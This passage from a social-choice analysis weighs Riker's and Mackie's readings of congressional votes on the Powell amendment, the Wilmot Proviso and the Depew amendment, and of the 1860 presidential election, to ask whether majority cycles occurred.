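| Year | Anti-segregation amendment | Fate of the bill in the House |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Adopted, 225–192 | Amended bill defeated, 194–224 |
| 1957 | Defeated | Plain bill killed, 208–203 |
| 1960 | Adopted, 218–181 | Amended bill passed, 206–189 |

In 1957 the House defeated the amendment and then killed the bill by striking out its enacting clause, the opening words that give it legal force, according to a chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*. Clinton and Meirowitz's *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis* (2003) gives the figures for that vote and for the passage of the 1960 bill. The 1960 amendment vote is in Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*.

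Mackie thinks the events of 1957 refute Riker's second version. He writes that legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the amendment in 1956 did vote strategically against it a year later. If their constituents had made such a vote impossible, they could not have cast it in 1957 either.

Riker might have replied that the first defeat changed the situation. In 1957 a northern Democrat could tell voters that the amendment had already defeated one school bill, whereas in 1956 he could only predict that it would. That reply would preserve the idea that members must be able to explain their votes. But it would also mean that the obstacle was temporary, not permanent, which would make the case a much weaker example of what is wrong with democracy.

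The 1957 result is also the closest thing to the missing vote, because the choice was between a bill without Powell's condition and no bill. The bill still lost, but by 5 votes, whereas the amended bill of 1956 had lost by 30. One would expect a smaller margin if the condition had driven some supporters away.

The margin was so small that three members changing sides would have reversed the outcome. The House was also newly elected and voting on a different bill, and Halleck complained that this bill, too, departed materially from the administration's proposal. So the 1957 vote is evidence against a 1956 majority for the plain bill and the whip count is evidence for one, but neither is conclusive. Perhaps the whip count should weigh more, since it concerns the 1956 bill itself. Either way, a cycle in 1956 remains possible, and Mackie's claim that none of Riker's cases contains one seems too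 strong.

In 1960 the House adopted the amendment and then passed the bill, which shows that the amendment was not enough by itself to defeat a school aid bill. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill beat both the unamended bill and no bill, and so was the Condorcet winner among the three.

### Did members expect the amendment to kill the bill?

Researchers can also test the strategic explanation directly. Clinton and Meirowitz describe the usual method, which James Enelow and David Koehler developed around 1980. The researcher lists the possible rankings, works out how a member with each ranking would vote sincerely and strategically, and assigns rankings to members using evidence such as interest-group ratings. The researcher then counts how many votes fit each pattern.

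To know how a strategic member would vote, though, the researcher must assume which option would win every one-to-one contest, including those that never took place. In the 1956 case, this means assuming an answer to the question in dispute. The ratings are also a problem because they usually summarise past votes, some of which may have been strategic.

Clinton and Meirowitz tried to avoid this by estimating what members thought they were voting for. Their model places every member and outcome on a two-dimensional map, where one dimension corresponds roughly to left and right and the other to civil rights. Members tend to vote for the outcome closer to them, with some random error. In 1956 a member who expected the amended bill to fail would have seen a vote for the amendment as a vote for no federal aid. The map should then show adopting the amendment and having no federal aid at the same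 point.

To locate the points, they combined the two 1956 votes with the later ones from 1957 and 1960 and made assumptions about how the outcomes were related. For example, they treated the three outcomes that left the country without federal school aid as a single point. They also allowed Republicans, southern Democrats and other Democrats to see the outcomes differently. The full dataset contained 173,598 individual votes on 452 questions.

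The two points did not coincide for any of the three groups, and a model that allowed them to differ fitted the votes much better than one that required them to be the same. Republicans came closest to the strategic pattern, which makes sense if some opponents of aid were using the amendment against the bill, but their two points still clearly differed. Clinton and Meirowitz concluded that the voting record gives no strong evidence that members expected the amendment to lead to the bill's defeat.

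This result counts against Riker's strategic explanation and against the idea that northern members knowingly sacrificed the bill. However, the estimates for Democrats are imprecise, and the model assumes that members' preferences stayed fixed over three Congresses in which the politics of civil rights was changing. The result is also not evidence against a natural cycle, because members who vote sincerely can move through a cycle without anyone foreseeing where the votes will lead.

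Finocchiaro and Jenkins read the votes differently. They reason that if some members vote strategically on an amendment and everyone votes sincerely on final passage, a model that assumes sincerity should classify votes on the amendment less accurately. This was the case in 1956, when their two-dimensional model correctly classified 78.5 per cent of votes on the Powell amendment and 86.7 per cent on the amended bill. But the model could also fit the amendment poorly if members had views about it that two dimensions do not capture.

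### How often an amendment kills a bill

A killer amendment is one that causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched for killer amendments in House roll calls from 1953 to 2004. In that period the House defeated 134 measures in recorded votes on final passage, 26 of them after adopting at least one amendment by roll call.

They then checked whether voting on those 26 measures involved two dimensions, whether the coalitions changed between the amendment and final passage, and whether both sincere and strategic voting seemed to be present. Eight cases remained. After reading contemporary reports and debates, they concluded that at most five, or just under 4 per cent of the defeated measures, were likely killer amendments, including the Powell amendment.

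One of the new cases was a 1974 bill to amend the Sugar Act. The House added protections for farm workers' pay, conservative Republicans turned against the bill, and it failed by 175 to 209. In 1983 some liberal Democrats withdrew their support for a spending bill because of an amendment restricting abortion coverage in federal health benefits, and the House rejected the bill by 141 to 259. One member said it would have passed if supporters of abortion rights had voted for it, but 60 members would have had to switch from no to yes. The sugar bill is therefore the more convincing case.

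The low count is consistent with other work on Congress. Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, used archival sources to trace what happened to the bills targeted by 76 alleged killer amendments in two Congresses of the 1990s. He could not attribute the defeat of any bill to the adoption of one of these amendments, and he found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

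These results weaken Riker's claim that manipulation is frequent, though the search has gaps. Before the reforms of the early 1970s, the House did not record individual votes in the Committee of the Whole, where it considers most amendments, so the search could have missed some early cases. Finocchiaro and Jenkins also point out that a credible threat of a killer amendment might keep a bill off the floor, in which case it would not appear among the 134 defeats.

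The count also does not measure how often cycles occurred. Strategic voting can kill a bill without a cycle, as it killed the plan for the park. The search also misses cycles that run in the opposite direction, in which majorities prefer the plain bill to the amended one, no bill to the plain one, and the amended bill to no bill. Members voting sincerely would then reject the amendment and defeat the plain bill, but the search includes only amendments that passed. The 1957 votes followed this sequence, though no vote compared the amended bill with no bill. The amended bill had lost by 30 votes the year before, so it probably would not have won.

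## The Wilmot Proviso and the Depew amendment

The roll calls of 1956 do not show whether there was a cycle in the Powell case, because the House never chose between the plain school bill and no bill. Riker also drew on two older episodes in which members of Congress attached a clause about slavery or race to a measure with another purpose. For the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, the vote totals come much closer to settling whether there was a cycle. The Depew amendment concerned a proposed change to the Constitution, which needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a majority could lose without any cycle or trick.

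### Polk's request for two million dollars

The United States had been at war with Mexico since May 1846, and President James K. Polk expected to gain territory. On Saturday 8 August, with Congress due to adjourn on Monday, he asked for $2 million to help settle the boundary. He wanted to be able to advance the money to the Mexican government as soon as it ratified a treaty. *The Wilmot Proviso 1*, by the history blogger elektratig (2008), reprints Polk's message and the bill from the *Congressional Globe*, the record of debates at the time. The bill provided for "extraordinary expenses" in dealings with foreign nations and let the president direct the spending, but it never mentioned Mexico.

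Polk had first hoped for a secret vote in the Senate, which the House would then ratify without debate, but the opposition Whigs insisted on publicity. When the request reached the House, a Whig moved to send it to committee, which elektratig takes to be an attempt to derail it. Democrats blocked the move, and the House limited further debate to two hours. In a second post, elektratig (2008) estimates that perhaps 172 of the 228 members came back for the evening session.

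That evening David Wilmot, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, moved an amendment requiring, as a condition of acquiring any Mexican territory, that "neither slavery nor involuntary servitude shall ever exist" there. The wording came largely from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*.

Wilmot does not seem to have wanted to kill the bill. In a later speech that elektratig (2009) quotes, he named six other members who had helped to draft the amendment and denied that its purpose was to embarrass the administration. Ohio Civil War Central's *Wilmot Proviso* offers an electoral motive. The Whigs were saying Polk was fighting to extend slavery, and northern Democrats faced congressional elections that year. Finkelman's *Wilmot Proviso (1846)* points out that the proviso let them support the war without supporting new slave states.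 Members with that aim would have wanted the money and the ban to pass together.

### Two claims that do not fit together

Riker compared three options: the appropriation with the proviso, the appropriation without it, and neither. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, another chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) finds that Riker claims both that the least-wanted option, no money and no ban on slavery, prevailed at first and that legislators' preferences formed a cycle.

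The two claims seem incompatible if they describe the same preferences. In a three-way cycle, every option beats one of the others, so none loses to both. If majorities preferred each version of the bill to passing no bill, then passing no bill was the least-wanted option and there was no cycle. Riker might have measured "least wanted" differently, perhaps by the Borda count, which can rank one option last even when majorities cycle. But under the usual majority comparison, evidence for either claim is evidence against the other.

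### The misread vote

Mackie's answer to the claim of a cycle is that Riker misread the vote in the congressional record, and that a correct reading leaves no cycle. The New World Encyclopedia's *Wilmot Proviso* gives these totals for the House on 8 August:

| Question | Yes–No | What the majority preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the Missouri Compromise line to the Pacific instead of banning slavery throughout | 54–89 | Full ban to dividing line |
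| Add the proviso | 83–64 | Amended bill to plain bill |
| Table the amended bill | 78–94 | Amended bill to no bill |
| Approve the amended bill | 85–80 | Amended bill to no bill |

To table a bill is to set it aside, usually for good, so the members who voted against tabling kept the amended bill alive.

A cycle among Riker's three options requires the amended bill to lose to either the plain bill or no bill. The House chose the amended bill over the plain bill when it added the proviso, and twice in one evening it voted for the amended bill over no bill. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill was the Condorcet winner, and it also beat the compromise line. The House did not vote between the plain bill and no bill, but neither result could have created a cycle, because the amended bill, unlike the amended school bill of 1956, won both of its contests.

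Small doubts about the figures do not change this. The American Battlefield Trust's *The Wilmot Proviso*, for example, gives the vote on the amendment as 84–64, one vote more than the more common total of 147. Turnout is a more serious concern, because 172 members voted on tabling but only 147 had voted earlier on the proviso. If 25 more members had voted on the proviso, at least 22 of them would have had to oppose it to defeat it, since a tied vote defeats an amendment. That is unlikely, since both sides had more members who could have voted and the House adopted the proviso again the following February.

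The voting also followed region more than party. A history excerpted by Dickinson College reports that every northern Whig and all but four northern Democrats supported the proviso, while every southern Democrat and all but two southern Whigs opposed it. This pattern suggests that members were voting on slavery itself.

Riker could still defend his claim of a cycle by arguing that some members voted for the amended bill but really preferred no bill. The margin on the last vote was five, so three such members would be enough to reverse the majority. Members could vote strategically even on this last vote, because the Senate had yet to act. A northern Whig who disliked the whole scheme could have voted for the amended bill to put his opposition to slavery on record, expecting the Senate to stop the bill. This isn't far-fetched, since many Whig opponents of the war were arguing by early 1848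 that the country should take no Mexican territory.

If Riker appealed to members' private preferences, the cycle would rest on a guess about their motives, and he would also need a majority that preferred the plain bill to no bill. Mackie alleges a factual mistake about a public record, which other people can check, so his correction is more secure than his argument about the Powell amendment. The recorded votes contain no cycle, though they can't rule one out in the members' private preferences.

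Levmore, who accepts Mackie's history for the sake of argument, replies that Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles, because members vote yes or no on one question at a time and two options cannot form a cycle. This is a fair warning against concluding from congressional records that cycles are rare. It supports Riker's reading of 1846 less, because two separate yes-or-no votes were enough to show that the amended bill beat both alternatives. Levmore also points out that amendment procedure finds the Condorcet winner if there is one, and judging by the recorded votes, it did so that evening.

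### How the bill died

Congress still ended the session with neither the money nor the ban. According to Mackie's summary, Riker held that this outcome, the least-wanted option, prevailed in the House. That can only be right as a description of what House members wanted, because the House passed the amended bill and sent it to the Senate, where it lapsed without a vote.

The Senate took up the bill late in its Monday session. Democrats hoped to remove the proviso and return the bill to the House for quick approval, according to the New World Encyclopedia. John Davis, a Massachusetts Whig, tried to prevent this by holding the floor until it was too late to send the bill back. Senators would then have had to accept or reject the appropriation with the proviso attached.

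According to the American Battlefield Trust, Davis planned to stop speaking eight minutes before the session expired. But the clocks in the two chambers were eight minutes apart, and the House adjourned before he had allowed a vote, so the bill failed, along with the proviso he was trying to save.

Ohio Civil War Central instead blames southerners for prolonging the debate, which would mean that opponents defeated the House majority deliberately rather than Davis doing so by accident. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln supports the accidental version, saying that the amendment's supporters meant to protect it with a delay that backfired. Three accounts to one isn't proof, but the version with Davis also specifies the plan and the mistake.

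Mackie attributes the failure to "mischiefs and blunders" rather than to any deep disequilibrium. He seems right about the cause, but the word "mischiefs" is a partial concession to Riker, because Davis was attempting agenda control. He meant to use up the time so that the Senate could not vote for the plain bill and had to choose between the amended bill and no bill. If he had read the time correctly, he might have succeeded.

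The outcome was also a poor guide to what members wanted. House members had just voted for the amended bill over no bill, and the Senate's Democrats wanted the unamended one. Riker may therefore have been right that the least-wanted option won. But he needed evidence that unstable preferences or the voting rule had produced this result. A missed deadline is not such evidence, because a legislature whose members all ranked the options identically could also run out of time.

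### What the House did when it had more time

Polk tried again in the next session. He wrote in his diary that Wilmot visited him on the evening of 23 December 1846. According to the entry, quoted in elektratig's *David Wilmot Confers With President Polk* (2010), Wilmot said he would not move the restriction again and would vote for the appropriation without it. But if someone else moved the restriction, he would "feel constrained to vote for it".

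If Polk recorded this accurately, Wilmot preferred the plain bill to no bill, and he voted for the ban partly because he had to answer for his vote. Riker saw similar pressure in the Powell case, but here it did not lead a member to give up the bill. The diary is Polk's own account of a private conversation, and Wilmot may have been telling Polk what he wanted to hear. Wilmot's ally Preston King gave notice six days later that he would reintroduce the proviso, and Wilmot later proposed it again himself.

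In February 1847 the House again adopted the proviso, as part of a $3 million appropriation. The Senate refused to accept it. Finkelman recounts that after a bitter debate the House agreed to the money without the ban. Members could have insisted on the proviso and ended with nothing, so they were choosing between the money alone and nothing, a comparison missing from 1846.

Together, the votes suggest that the House ranked the amended bill first, the plain bill second and no bill last. The evidence comes from two sessions, so some members may have changed their minds in between, but both sessions were in the same Congress.

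The proviso failed because the two chambers disagreed. Ohio Civil War Central describes the Senate as evenly split between the sections, whereas northern members could outvote southern ones in the House. Two chambers can each have a consistent majority ranking and still block each other's first choice. A populist may ask which chamber spoke for the people. That question is about representation, and it would arise even if majorities never cycled. The quarrel over slavery in the territories later broke up the party system.

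### Direct election and the Depew amendment

State legislatures chose US senators until 1913. Reformers wanted voters to choose them directly, which required a constitutional amendment. Members of Congress proposed this as early as 1826, and the Heritage Foundation's *Popular Election of Senators* counts 187 further resolutions before Congress approved one. The House passed six proposals before the Senate agreed to any.

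The Depew amendment, named after Chauncey Depew, a Republican senator from New York, would have put Senate elections under federal control. Many southern Democrats favoured direct election, but their states kept Black citizens from voting, and federal control threatened that. According to Riker, opponents of direct election could therefore turn these southern supporters against the combined proposal by attaching the amendment, and this manoeuvre delayed a reform that a majority wanted.

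Riker's account of the Depew amendment has the same structure as his account of the Powell amendment, and Mackie gives his chapters on the two cases the same main title, *Assuming irrational actors*. The complaint is about how Riker explained behaviour. Reformers who wanted direct election with or without federal control could have saved it by voting against Depew's clause. If opponents could use the same trick for years, those reformers must have kept failing to see it or refusing to respond. One can defend them, as Riker defended the northern members of 1956, by saying that they couldn't easily explain a vote against protecting Black voters. But that defence needs evidence that it fits these senators, and the reform's failure is not enough.

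The two-thirds requirement complicates both sides' explanations. Adding a clause to a proposed constitutional amendment takes a simple majority, while approving the whole proposal takes two thirds. Suppose 88 senators are divided as follows:

| Senators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Direct election with federal control | Direct election without it | No reform |
| 20 | Direct election without federal control | No reform | Direct election with it |
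| 20 | No reform | Direct election without federal control | Direct election with it |

With 88 senators voting, a two-thirds majority requires 59 votes. Direct election without federal control would pass by 68 to 20. But 48 senators, a majority, sincerely prefer to add federal control, so it is added. The combined proposal then gets 48 votes to 40, 11 short of the 59 required, and the reform fails.

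Everyone in this example votes sincerely, and there is no cycle. Majorities rank direct election with federal control first, direct election without it second and no reform last. No reform still wins because the rules protect the existing constitution against a simple majority. So even if Depew's clause did stop the reform, it would not follow that preferences had cycled or that anyone had voted strategically. The 48 could have saved the reform by voting against the clause, provided they knew that they would fall short at the next stage. They may have misjudged the votes rather than acted irrationally, which somewhat weakens Mackie's charge as well.

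### Was there enough support to delay?

Riker's claim of delay also requires the Senate to have been ready to approve direct election without the clause. Public support or a House majority would not have been enough. According to the National Archives, the House passed several resolutions during the 1890s, and the Senate refused even to vote on them. Senators could therefore block the reform without using an amendment.

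Pressure on senators then grew from outside the Senate. States began to apply for a constitutional convention, which Congress must call if two thirds of the state legislatures ask for one, and the number of applications was approaching that threshold by the time Congress acted. By 1912, 29 of the 48 states were also letting voters choose senators under the old system. Senator William Borah said in 1911 that he would not have been in the Senate without direct election. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that a scandal over the selection of William Lorimer of Illinois added to the pressure. These changes give a simpler explanation of the timing than a single clause does, because they altered both who sat in the Senate and what senators risked by refusing direct election.

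The votes of 1911 partly test how senators ranked the options. In February a version that preserved Congress's power over elections received a majority, 54 to 33, but fell four votes short of the two thirds it needed. This is the best evidence for Riker, since it shows a majority losing after a dispute over federal control. But the two-thirds rule would produce the same result without a cycle, as in the example above.

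After a new Congress met, the House passed a resolution with a clause giving state legislatures sole control over the times, places and manner of Senate elections. The Heritage Foundation explains that this clause, known as the "race rider", would have prevented Congress from interfering with state laws that disenfranchised Black voters. Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas proposed a substitute without the rider. The Senate split 44 to 44 on the substitute in June, and Vice President James Sherman broke the tie in Bristow's favour.

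More than two thirds of the Senate then approved the resolution. If the same 88 senators voted, it needed at least 59 votes, so at least 15 of the 44 who had opposed Bristow's substitute must have voted for the resolution that contained it. They disliked the federal power but accepted it to get direct election. Riker's mechanism works only if enough senators who disliked that power preferred no reform, and by June 1911 too few did.

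Depew's clause asserted federal control more forcefully than Bristow's substitute, which only left Congress with a power it already had. Some of those 15 might have refused Depew's clause, and senators' preferences had probably changed by then anyway. The correction to Riker is therefore less secure here than over the Wilmot Proviso, where the error concerned how the House had voted, because it depends on what senators would have done with a different proposal in earlier years. Riker's version could still explain a short delay around February 1911, but it explains the decades before poorly because the Senate had long refused to vote.

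The House insisted on the race rider for about a year after Bristow's victory. In 1912 it accepted direct election on the Senate's terms, much as the House of 1847 had accepted Polk's appropriation without the proviso.

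## The presidential election of 1860

The returns from the presidential election of 1860 show much less about voters' preferences than a congressional roll call, which records how each member chose between two alternatives. Almost 4.7 million men voted, each for a single candidate or ticket, and a ballot for Abraham Lincoln does not show whether the voter preferred Stephen Douglas to John Bell. Riker nevertheless found a majority cycle among these three candidates. Confirming or rejecting it requires guessing the voters' second and third choices.

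Riker also treated the election as the climax of his story about slavery in American politics. As Mackie summarises it in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Democratic leaders used the Missouri Compromise of 1820 to suppress the slavery issue, and northern Whigs, who belonged to the weaker party, looked for an issue that would split the Democrats. Riker considered the Wilmot Proviso their first attempt to contrive a cycle and Lincoln's election the last and most successful.

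### The votes

The Democratic Party split in 1860 over slavery in the western territories. Douglas, the northern Democrats' candidate, supported "popular sovereignty", which would have let the voters of each territory decide. Southern Democrats wanted a pro-slavery platform and nominated the vice president, John Breckinridge. Lincoln's Republicans opposed any further spread of slavery. Bell's Constitutional Union Party, made up mostly of former Whigs, avoided the subject. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *That's The Ticket* gives these totals:

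| Candidate | Popular votes | Share | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 1,865,908 | 39.8% | 180 |
| Douglas | 1,380,202 | 29.5% | 12 |
| Breckinridge | 848,019 | 18.1% | 72 |
| Bell | 590,901 | 12.6% | 39 |

Even voters' first choices are not entirely certain. According to Macmillan's *Republican Victory in 1860*, Lincoln's name was not on the ballot in ten of the fifteen slave states. The election was in effect two contests, Lincoln against Douglas in the North and Breckinridge against Bell in the South.

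In several northern states, Lincoln's opponents also combined their electors on a single "fusion" ticket. The usual totals include these ballots in the votes for Douglas or Breckinridge. Counted separately, they leave Douglas with about 1.0 million votes and Breckinridge with about 673,000. So roughly 550,000 ballots, or 12 per cent of the total, show only that the voter opposed Lincoln.

### The cycle in Riker's estimates

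Riker divided each candidate's voters among the possible rankings of the four men. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, converted his estimates into percentages of all voters. Sorted by the three comparisons that matter, they look like this:

| Voted for | Share of voters | Preferred Douglas to Lincoln | Preferred Lincoln to Bell | Preferred Bell to Douglas |
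|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 39.8% | 0% | 39.8% | 30.2% |
| Douglas | 29.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Breckinridge | 18.2% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Bell | 12.6% | 6.2% | 0% | 12.6% |
| All voters | 100% | 53.8% | 54.3% | 51.7% |

Each of the last three columns ends in a majority (small differences in the sums are due to rounding). Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell and Bell beats Douglas, while Breckinridge loses to all three. Tabarrok and Spector call the contests in this cycle dead heats with margins below 1 per cent, but the percentages they print give margins of 7.5, 8.5 and 3.4 points.

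Bell's majority over Douglas is the smallest, and most of it comes from Lincoln's voters. Riker assumed that 76 per cent of them ranked Bell above Douglas. If one in twenty of Lincoln's voters ranked Douglas above Bell instead, Douglas would beat Bell as well as Lincoln and Breckinridge, so he would be the Condorcet winner and there would be no cycle.

### How many Lincoln voters Bell needed

The popular vote shows the least that Riker had to assume about voters' preferences between Bell and Douglas. The four candidates received 4,685,030 votes, so a majority was a little over 2,342,515. If Bell kept all his own voters and every Breckinridge voter preferred him to Douglas, he would have 1,438,920 votes and need about 903,600 more. These could come only from Lincoln's 1,865,908 voters, 48.4 per cent of whom would have had to prefer Bell to Douglas.

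The requirement rises quickly if some of Breckinridge's voters preferred Douglas:

| Breckinridge voters who preferred Bell to Douglas | Lincoln voters Bell needed |
|---|---|
| All | 48.4% |
| Three quarters | 59.8% |
| Half | 71.2% |
| A quarter | 82.5% |

It is generous to assume that all of Breckinridge's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. Bell was a southerner and a slave owner, but he had opposed the proposed pro-slavery constitution for Kansas, which made him suspect in the Deep South, according to Marquette University Law School's *Could Lincoln Have Been Defeated in 1860?* Most of Breckinridge's voters were also Democrats, like Douglas. Riker split them almost evenly between Bell and Douglas, so he needed a large share of Lincoln's voters to prefer Bell.

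Local rivalry and old party ties might support that share. Douglas was Lincoln's main opponent in the North, and partisans often dislike their main opponent more than a distant third candidate. Lincoln and many of his supporters had also once been Whigs, like Bell. But Bell was Breckinridge's main opponent in the South, so if rivalry pushed Lincoln's voters towards Bell, it probably also pushed Breckinridge's voters towards Douglas. Bell would then have needed even more of Lincoln's voters.

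The fusion ballots could lower these thresholds a little. The standard totals include about 376,000 of them in Douglas's vote, but some of those voters must have preferred Bell. If a fifth did, the share of Lincoln's voters Bell needs would fall by about four percentage points in each row. That would help Riker's case, but Bell would still need about two thirds of Lincoln's voters if Breckinridge's split evenly.

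Douglas's majority over Lincoln is also a guess, but a much safer one. He needed 67 per cent of the combined Bell and Breckinridge vote. If all of Bell's voters preferred him to Lincoln, he would lose only if more than 56 per cent of Breckinridge's voters preferred Lincoln, the candidate most hostile to slavery. According to a history excerpted by House Divided, a Dickinson College website, many southern radicals did want a Republican victory because it would encourage secession, but they seem very unlikely to have made up most of Breckinridge's 848,000 voters.

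### Mackie's estimates and the historians' survey

Mackie rejects Riker's assumption that three quarters of Lincoln's voters ranked Bell second as implausible. His main evidence, as reported in *1860 and Electoral Systems* on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, is that Bell received only about 2 per cent of the vote in the states Lincoln carried. Without Riker's assumption, the cycle disappears.

The 2 per cent is suggestive, but it measures only first choices, and a compromise candidate can be almost everyone's second choice while getting very few first-choice votes. The figure also understates Bell's support in states such as New York, where his followers voted for a fusion ticket. Mackie's evidence suggests that Riker's estimate is too high but doesn't show what the right figure is.

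To get a more independent estimate, Tabarrok and Spector posted surveys to 100 historians of the Civil War era, asking what percentage of each candidate's voters held each plausible ranking. Twenty-one replied, and 13 gave complete answers. On average, those 13 estimated that 47 per cent of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas, compared with Riker's 76 per cent. This is just short of the 48.4 per cent that Bell would have needed even if every Breckinridge voter had supported him.

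The historians gave Bell more of Breckinridge's voters than Riker had, 62 per cent compared with 49, but not enough for Bell to beat Douglas. On the average of their estimates, Douglas wins by 16.9 percentage points over Lincoln, 15.1 over Bell and 58.3 over Breckinridge, and Bell narrowly beats Lincoln. Two of the three majorities in Riker's cycle are therefore reversed, and Douglas is the Condorcet winner.

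These figures depend on correcting an apparent misprint. The published lists of both Riker's and the historians' estimates show a large group of Breckinridge voters ranking Lincoln above Douglas, which would contradict the published results. *1860 Presidential Election* (Ratliff 2016), a handout for a course on voting theory, lists the historians' rankings with Douglas above Lincoln for this group.

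The thirteen historians surveyed were not a sample of the 1860 electorate, and they may have relied on the same books. Tabarrok and Spector also found it difficult to measure how far the answers varied, so they published only the average. That average contains no cycle, but some of the historians' individual estimates may have. Still, the historians had written about the period, and the survey was not designed to defend democracy against Riker's argument. It seems to be the best evidence available on the disputed second choices, and it favours Mackie.

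### Who would have won under other rules

In *Antebellum politics concluded*, the next chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) applies five voting rules to his own estimates, and Douglas wins under all of them. The rules are pairwise majority voting; the Borda count; approval voting in which each voter supports two candidates; negative plurality, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins; and a runoff between the two candidates with the most first choices. All except negative plurality rank the candidates in the order Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge.

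Applying the same rules to the other two sets of estimates gives these winners:

| Rule | Riker's estimates | Historians' average | Mackie's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Lincoln | Lincoln | Lincoln |
| Pairwise majority | None (cycle) | Douglas | Douglas |
| Borda count | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |
| Two votes each | Bell | Douglas | Douglas |
| Negative plurality | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |
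| Runoff | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |

If Riker's estimates are right, three candidates could have won under reasonable rules, and pairwise votes would not have produced a clear winner. Even so, Douglas wins under three of the six rules. With the historians' average, he wins under every rule except plurality. Tabarrok and Spector show that he wins even if a first choice counts for more than twice as much as a second choice and lower choices count for nothing. They conclude that Douglas plausibly best represented the voters' preferences.

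Mackie's result for approval voting depends on everyone casting exactly two votes. The outcome is less predictable if voters can support as many candidates as they like, because a ranking does not show how many candidates a voter would approve. Tabarrok and Spector calculated the result for 177,147 combinations of ballots under each set of estimates and found a wide range of possible outcomes.

All these calculations hold the candidates and the voters' opinions fixed, but a real change of rules would not have kept them fixed. Douglas campaigned across the country, while Lincoln's party concentrated on the free states and did not campaign in ten southern ones. If second choices had counted, the Republicans would have had more reason to seek support in the South. Tabarrok and Spector add that Lincoln could easily have lost his party's nomination to William Seward of New York. Their results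 are better evidence about what voters wanted in 1860 than about who would have become president under another system.

### How the Electoral College elected Lincoln

Electors from each state, rather than a national popular vote, decide who becomes president. Each state has as many electors as it has senators and representatives combined, and in 1860 nearly every state gave all of its electors to the ticket with the most votes there. A candidate needed 152 of the 303 electoral votes to win.

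This helped Lincoln, whose support was concentrated in the free states. In New York he received 53.7 per cent of the vote and all 35 electors, while the fusion ticket received 305,101 votes and no electors. Nationally, Lincoln won one elector for about every 10,400 popular votes, while Douglas, who came second in many states, won one for about every 115,000. Douglas carried only Missouri and took three of New Jersey's seven electors.

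The division of the vote among Lincoln's three opponents explains his lead in the national popular vote but not his victory in the Electoral College. The Faculty Lounge's *Would Lincoln Still Have Won in 1860 with Condorcet Voting?* (2017) points out that he had an absolute majority in 15 states. A candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters beats every rival head to head, so Lincoln would have carried those states under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner. He could have lost only California, Oregon and his four electors from New Jersey. Marquette University Law School calculates that even against a single opponent who received all the other votes, about 60 per cent of the total, Lincoln would have won by 169 electoral votes to 134.

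Counting votes state by state was therefore enough to defeat Douglas, whatever the voters' second choices were. Mackie attributes Lincoln's victory to both the uncounted second choices and the Electoral College, but the Electoral College seems to have been decisive. A national runoff would have let voters choose between Lincoln and Douglas, but separate runoffs in each state would still have elected Lincoln.

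Riker can fairly say that the rule decided this election. A majority preferred Douglas to Lincoln by Riker's estimates, the historians' and Mackie's, yet Lincoln became president. Mackie answers that one badly designed rule gave a different result from the others. He argues that the framers intended the presidential election system to be antimajoritarian, and that advocates of democracy therefore have no obligation to defend it.

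Mackie's case that the voters had a coherent collective preference is stronger than Riker's case against it. If the historians are roughly right, a majority preferred Douglas to each of his rivals, and rules that count more than first choices also select him. The rules produce different winners because they use different amounts of information, and a rule that ignores second choices can easily fail to select a candidate like Douglas.

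To show that the voters had a consistent preference, however, Mackie has to say that the election failed to carry it out. On his account, anyone who took Lincoln's victory as the will of the people was wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from the returns alone. The Electoral College is not entirely to blame, because Lincoln would also have won a national plurality vote, which is a standard way to hold democratic elections. The 1860 election is good evidence that an election can misrepresent the popular will, though only weak evidence that no such will exists.

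### If no candidate had won a majority

Lincoln won 180 electoral votes, but he would have fallen to 145, short of a majority, if about 24,400 New York voters had switched to the fusion ticket. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote. Some of his opponents were hoping for this.

Under the Twelfth Amendment, the House chooses from the three candidates with the most electoral votes. In the actual count, those were Lincoln, Breckinridge and Bell. Douglas, probably the Condorcet winner among the voters, came fourth and would have been ineligible unless the change in New York had also moved him ahead of Bell.

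Lincoln led the popular vote in 17 of the 33 states, exactly the number he needed to win in the House if every delegation followed its state's voters. But the outgoing House would probably have made the choice, as it had after the election of 1824, and its members would have had their own reasons for supporting or blocking each candidate. Tabarrok and Spector think the result would have been unpredictable.

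Joerg Knipprath, a law professor, cites the historian Samuel Eliot Morison's view that Jefferson Davis, a senator from Mississippi and later president of the Confederacy, was counting on the House to deadlock over the choice of president. The Senate, which had a Democratic majority, would have chosen the vice president. Davis expected it to pick Joseph Lane of Oregon, Breckinridge's running mate, who would have acted as president if the House had not chosen one by inauguration day.

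Breckinridge's biographer William Davis, whom Tabarrok and Spector cite, describes a different plan, in which Jefferson Davis wanted Breckinridge, Douglas and Bell to withdraw together in favour of a compromise candidate. Jefferson Davis persuaded Breckinridge to accept the nomination to put pressure on the other two, but Douglas refused to withdraw, and Breckinridge felt honour-bound to stay in the race. Neither version of the plan worked, but both accounts fit Riker's picture of political strategy because they describe a politician trying to change the choice facing the country.

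### Lincoln's question to Douglas

Riker attributed the Democratic split to a successful strategy of Lincoln's. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. The following year, Lincoln ran against Douglas for the Senate in Illinois. At a debate in Freeport, he asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood.

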